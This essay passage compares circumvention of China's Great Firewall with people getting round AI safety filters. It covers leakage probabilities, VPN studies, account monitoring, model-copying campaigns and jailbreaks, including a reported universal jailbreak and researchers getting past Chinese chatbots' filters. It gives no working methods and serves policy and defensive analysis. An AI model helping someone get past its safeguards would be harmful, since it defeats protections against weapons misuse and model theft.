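AI filters can also block harmless use that companies earn money from. When a programmer asks an AI to help fix a security flaw, the request can look much like one for help with an attack. A filter strict enough to catch every request for help with an attack would therefore also stop many paying programmers. Biology questions had much less protection from blocking at Fable 5's launch, when Anthropic was willing to block almost all of them to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

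An AI company also has more choices than blocking both or neither. It can send a doubtful request to a weaker model, which is still somewhat useful to a harmless user and gives less help to a harmful one. Because the company can read the text, a better classifier may separate requests that an older one confused. A censor who lacks the key to an encrypted connection, however, gains nothing by reading it more carefully.

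Reading requests more carefully does not help when a vaccine researcher and a weapon maker would ask for exactly the same thing. The company then has to decide whom to trust, and anyone who passes its identity checks can hide a harmful request among legitimate ones.

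## Can a filter that some people get round still do its job?

Neither the Great Firewall nor any AI company's filter stops everyone who tries to get past it. That is acceptable to a government that wants to keep most people from reading about a massacre, but not to a company that wants to keep weapons instructions from one determined person.

Suppose that n people try to get past a filter and that each has an independent chance p of succeeding. Then:

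average share who succeed = p

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person has a 1% chance of getting past the filter and 1,000 people try, about 990 fail, but it is almost certain (over 99.99%) that somebody succeeds. To bring the chance that anyone succeeds below 10%, the company would have to reduce each person's chance to about 0.01%. In practice the attempts are not independent, because people share methods. A jailbreak that one person publishes may work for everyone until the company fixes it.

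### How many people get past the Firewall?

Published estimates of VPN use in China range from 3% to 30% of internet users. Batke and Edelson (2026), in *Behind the Great Firewall*, narrowed this range using more than 100,000 documents that an anonymous source leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that builds surveillance and censorship systems. The leak included weekly reports on internet traffic in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, where Geedge ran a field test in 2022 and 2023. Batke and Edelson used the reports from January to July 2023 on two of the region's three main carriers.

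The researchers first set an upper limit on how much traffic VPNs could have carried to and from blocked sites. Traffic to and from other countries averaged just over 4% of all the traffic that crossed the region's border, and it never reached 6%. Even if all of it had been VPN traffic to blocked sites, it would have made up only about 4% of the total on average.

For a lower limit, Batke and Edelson used Geedge's counts of the network addresses that connected to certain foreign apps, most of which the Firewall blocked. Google had the most, about 48,000 on an average day. They treated each address as one person, doubled the number to allow for missing data, and rounded it up to 100,000, or 0.4% of the population. They concluded that the share of people using VPNs was probably in the low single digits. Even if the rate in the rest of China were two or three times as high, they think it would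 still be below 10%.

Neither limit is firm. The upper limit is a share of traffic, and the share of users could be larger. If VPN users sent only a quarter of their traffic through a VPN and otherwise used the internet as much as everyone else, 4% of traffic could come from 16% of users. The lower limit may include many people who never reached Google, since the average was 1.7 megabytes per address per day, less than a single search needs. It also leaves out anyone on an unapproved VPN, which would have hidden the destination from Geedge. The people it does include probably used state-approved VPNs, which businesses rely on and the authorities can monitor.

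Xinjiang is also an unusual place to measure, because the authorities there have severely punished people just for having WhatsApp on their phones. Human Rights in China warns in its June digital rights report (HRIC, 2026) that this greatly limits what the findings can show about other regions.

Older evidence also suggests that only a small minority of people get round the firewall. The political scientist Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, cited surveys in which 3% to 5% of urban residents reported using a VPN. Among Twitter users who regularly shared their location, Roberts also found about as many in mainland China as in Hong Kong, where Twitter was not blocked, although the mainland had around 100 times as many people online.

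### A cheap market with few customers

Price does not explain why so few people get past the Firewall. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (Habib, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies the commercial proxy services that people in China call "airports". The researchers found 3,431 websites selling them, and people in the trade said that several hundred operators supplied the market. Survey respondents who used only airports paid a median of $2.80 a month. In the researchers' tests, downloads through an airport were typically about twice as fast as direct downloads from abroad.

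Of the 1,667 people who completed the survey, 55% used airports, which sell subscriptions for getting past the Firewall. The researchers recruited them through anti-censorship channels, so the figure shows how people get past the Firewall, not how many do. The authorities regularly block or shut down airports, but enough independent operators exist to keep the market going. Seventeen people said they already needed a way past the Firewall to buy a subscription. Customers also complained of unstable connections, and some kept a second subscription in case the first stopped working.

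Many airports also censor what their customers can see. Habib and colleagues tried 368 sensitive sites through 15 airports, and only two airports allowed access to all of them. Twelve airports blocked sites linked to Falun Gong, and nine blocked news outlets. The researchers suspect that some operators do this for ideological reasons and others to attract less official attention. Customers may not mind much, because many seem to want services such as Netflix and ChatGPT more than political news. Someone can therefore get past the Firewall every day and still see little of what the state most wants to hide.

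### Inconvenience as a method

Roberts divides Chinese censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means threatening people with punishment, and flooding means burying unwelcome news under distracting material. Friction means making information harder, but not impossible, to reach. In a 2018 interview in The Monkey Cage, *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts calls friction "censorship through inconvenience".

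Friction works like a tax, because people have to spend time or money to get blocked information. Those who want it badly enough do so, while the rest use a Chinese alternative. A survey in *Censored*, Roberts's 2018 book, suggests that few people want it that badly. Of the urban residents surveyed, 60% had ever used the internet, and 52% of those users knew that the Firewall existed and that there were ways round it. So 31% of everyone surveyed knew they could get past the Firewall, but only 5% ever had, or about one in six of those who knew.

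In Roberts's survey, many of the people who hadn't got past the Firewall said that they had no reason to, didn't know how, or found it too much trouble. Very few mentioned fear. Those willing to get past it tended to be younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics.

In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018), Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested what happens when bypassing the Firewall involves almost no inconvenience. They randomly divided 1,800 university students in Beijing into groups and gave some of them free bypass tools for 18 months. Nearly half of these students never used the tools. Fewer than 5% of the students given the tools without further encouragement used them to read foreign news, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by Stanford University's SCCEI.

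Other students also received newsletters about foreign sites, followed by quizzes with small cash prizes. Their average time on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the prizes stopped. They also became more sceptical of the government. About 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. Chen and Yang infer that the students had undervalued foreign news because they had little experience of it.

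The news spread slowly to other students. A student who knew about a censored event raised the chance that a roommate without access would know about it by about 12 percentage points. Chen and Yang used such results to simulate how many students would correctly answer a question about the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak on offshore companies:

| Simulated policy | Students who would answer correctly |
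|---|---|
| Existing censorship | About 65% |
| Free access for all students | About 68% |
| Free access and temporary encouragement for all | 98% |
| After the free access ends | More than 90% |

The simulation assumes that the government would not react, but Chen and Yang expect that giving everyone access would provoke a crackdown. Still, access alone had little effect, which supports their conclusion that the government "can afford to leave some holes open".

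A filter that some people get round can still do its job only while few people want to get round it. When China suddenly blocked Instagram during the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, people who were used to the app downloaded what Roberts and a co-author believe were millions of VPNs. Many then visited other blocked sites. The Geedge reports show a similar surge in late May and early June 2023, when WhatsApp use in Xinjiang rose several hundredfold or more within weeks. Batke and Edelson don't know why, but suspect a new tool or a temporary gap in the blocking.

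The success of friction in China is weak evidence that a leaky filter can stop a would-be weapon maker. Most of the students saw little value in foreign news, so they didn't look for it. Someone who is already trying to make a weapon knows what to ask for and has a reason to keep trying.

### From blocking to identifying

In late 2026, Chinese institutions began to shift their emphasis from blocking towards finding and punishing the people who get past the Firewall, according to China Digital Times' *【CDT周报】第292期* (2026), a weekly digest from a site that archives censored material. The team behind a popular dissident account on X searched the purchasing notices of 2,952 universities and found that 228 of them (about 8%) had bought or renewed systems for monitoring VPN use within a year.

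Hospitals and government offices were buying similar equipment. The table draws on that digest and on a China Digital Times timeline of the campaign.

| Buyer | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Taiyuan Normal University | Recognise at least 70 circumvention programs, build risk profiles and keep records for six months |
| A vocational college in Yiwu | Show each account's foreign browsing and recognise at least 200 airports, as well as visits to sites such as the BBC's |
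| Suzhou's health information centre | Detect private use of cross-border VPNs |
| Henan Provincial People's Hospital | A security gateway to stop circumvention |
| The government of Hua County, Henan | Punish users who break the rules, record what they visit and save copies of the pages |

The notices show what the buyers wanted, not how well the systems work. For example, some buyers required the system to decrypt traffic, which it may not be able to do. The total of 228 includes renewals, and without a figure for an earlier year, we can't tell how fast purchases grew. Blocking has also continued. Chinascope's *Documents on China’s Crackdown on Cross-Border Internet Access and VPN Use* (2026) describes an April campaign that reportedly included more aggressive technical restrictions.

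Warnings and punishments accompanied the purchases. IANS's *Internet censorship deepens in China as universities tighten surveillance of students* (2026) reports that universities in several provinces made students attend security meetings, sign pledges and report suspected violations before a Communist Party meeting in October. One university department told students that using circumvention software was illegal, even if they needed it to find academic papers. In Xinjiang, police detained a lecturer for reading foreign sites and reposting material from them, and the college then dismissed the lecturer. The developers of an open-source proxy protocol say a court sentenced one of their contributors to three and a half years in prison.

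In Roberts's terms, China is adding fear to friction. In 2017 Roberts wrote that the authorities rarely punished ordinary people for what they said online and mostly threatened journalists, activists and others with large audiences. Now they are threatening students over what they read. A draft cybercrime law would also tighten the rules that tie online activity to real names, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026), which describes the bill as a serious threat to human rights. NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People’s Republic of China* lists the law as not yet enacted.

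### From messages to accounts

AI companies have likewise gone from checking single messages to watching accounts. One reason is that a filter that forgets each attempt lets people keep trying. If each attempt has a chance d of drawing attention to the person behind it, then:

chance of escaping notice after k attempts = (1 − d)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of being detected, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 37% chance of escaping notice, and someone who makes 500 has less than a 1% chance. A filter that some people get round can therefore still help detect those who keep trying. This advantage disappears if they can start again under a new name, which is why companies combine monitoring with identity checks.

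Account monitoring can also expose bulk copying. HRIC reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5, 2026. That averages only about 26 exchanges per account per day.

A Chinese university and an AI company have very different powers over the people they identify. The university can damage a student's career and pass evidence to police, who can detain people. An AI company can weaken its answers or close an account, and the user can usually go to a competitor. Losing an account can still hurt a business that depends on it, and the consequences can be much more serious if the company reports a user to the police.

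The privacy objection applies to both, because monitoring meant to find a few people has to collect information about many others. In October, a student in Zhejiang reported being called in by the university for visiting "sensitive" foreign websites. The student said the websites were an English test's site and the immigration sites of New Zealand and Australia, all opened without circumvention software.

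An AI company may hold more intimate material than a list of websites. People ask chatbots about illness, debt and legal trouble, and a record of many conversations can reveal things that no single message does. A purpose such as preventing a chemical attack may justify some monitoring, but thieves can still steal the records, and a government can demand them for purposes the company never intended. Companies can reduce the danger by monitoring only for a few serious risks and deleting the records of people they have cleared.

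### How much leakage can each goal bear?

The same leakage rate can be trivial for one restriction and disastrous for another. The table applies a rate of 3%, chosen for illustration, to four kinds of AI restriction.

| Restriction | What 3% leakage would mean | Does it defeat the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | 3 in 100 people see the forbidden answers | Usually not |
| Material unsuitable for children | Children see 3% of what the filter should block | Not for most material |
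| Bulk copying of a model | A campaign of 28.8 million requests still gets 864,000 answers | Quite possibly |
| Dangerous weapons knowledge | 30 of every 1,000 people who try get detailed help | Yes |

A state that censors chatbots to shape majority opinion can tolerate several percent of users getting round the filter, and perhaps many more if those users already know what the state is hiding. Ablove and colleagues got past the filters of five Chinese chatbots for every question the services had blocked, but most users have no reason to try. The limit is lower during a protest or a disaster, when more people look for forbidden information and a few may be enough to organise others. A filter that meets the state's goal can still be objectionable, because it works by keeping people ignorant.

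**Material unsuitable for children.** For sexual or violent material, most of the benefit comes from preventing accidental and casual exposure. A filter that prevents 97% of that exposure provides most of the benefit, even if some teenagers get round it on purpose. A company should tolerate far less leakage of advice that encourages self-harm, because a single conversation could contribute to a death. Stricter age checks can also block legitimate users. In June 2026, according to HRIC, Meta suspended the accounts of politicians, media outlets and others in Taiwan for supposedly being under 13, and later blamed a fault in its AI age-verification system.

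**Bulk copying of a model.** One answer is almost no use to a company that wants to copy a model, so a filter's value depends on how many answers the company can collect before the provider stops it. Nobody has published how many are enough, and the number probably depends on the ability being copied. The 864,000 answers in the table are more than five times the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Still, a provider can make copying impractical without stopping every request. At the roughly 1,150 exchanges per account in the Alibaba case, 28.8 million exchanges take about 25,000 accounts. They would take 288,000 if the provider closed each account after 100 exchanges. A delay of some months may be enough if the aim is to keep a lead over competitors, but the provider can't take back answers that a competitor has already used for training.

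When a filter is meant to block dangerous weapons knowledge, one capable person getting round it could be enough to defeat its purpose. But a single leaked answer may do little harm. If someone needed ten answers and each had an independent 50% chance of getting through, all ten would get through on the first try only about once in a thousand times. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, and even Anthropic's strongest published design had one serious vulnerability in testing.

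A weapons filter that fails 3% of the time still stops most of the people who try, including those who would give up at the first refusal. It also gives a company more time to notice those who persist. But the company can't treat a low average failure rate as proof of safety, because the people who get through are likely to be the most skilled and determined. It has to plan for some of them to succeed and rely on other barriers, such as controls on dangerous materials, to stop them from using what they learn.
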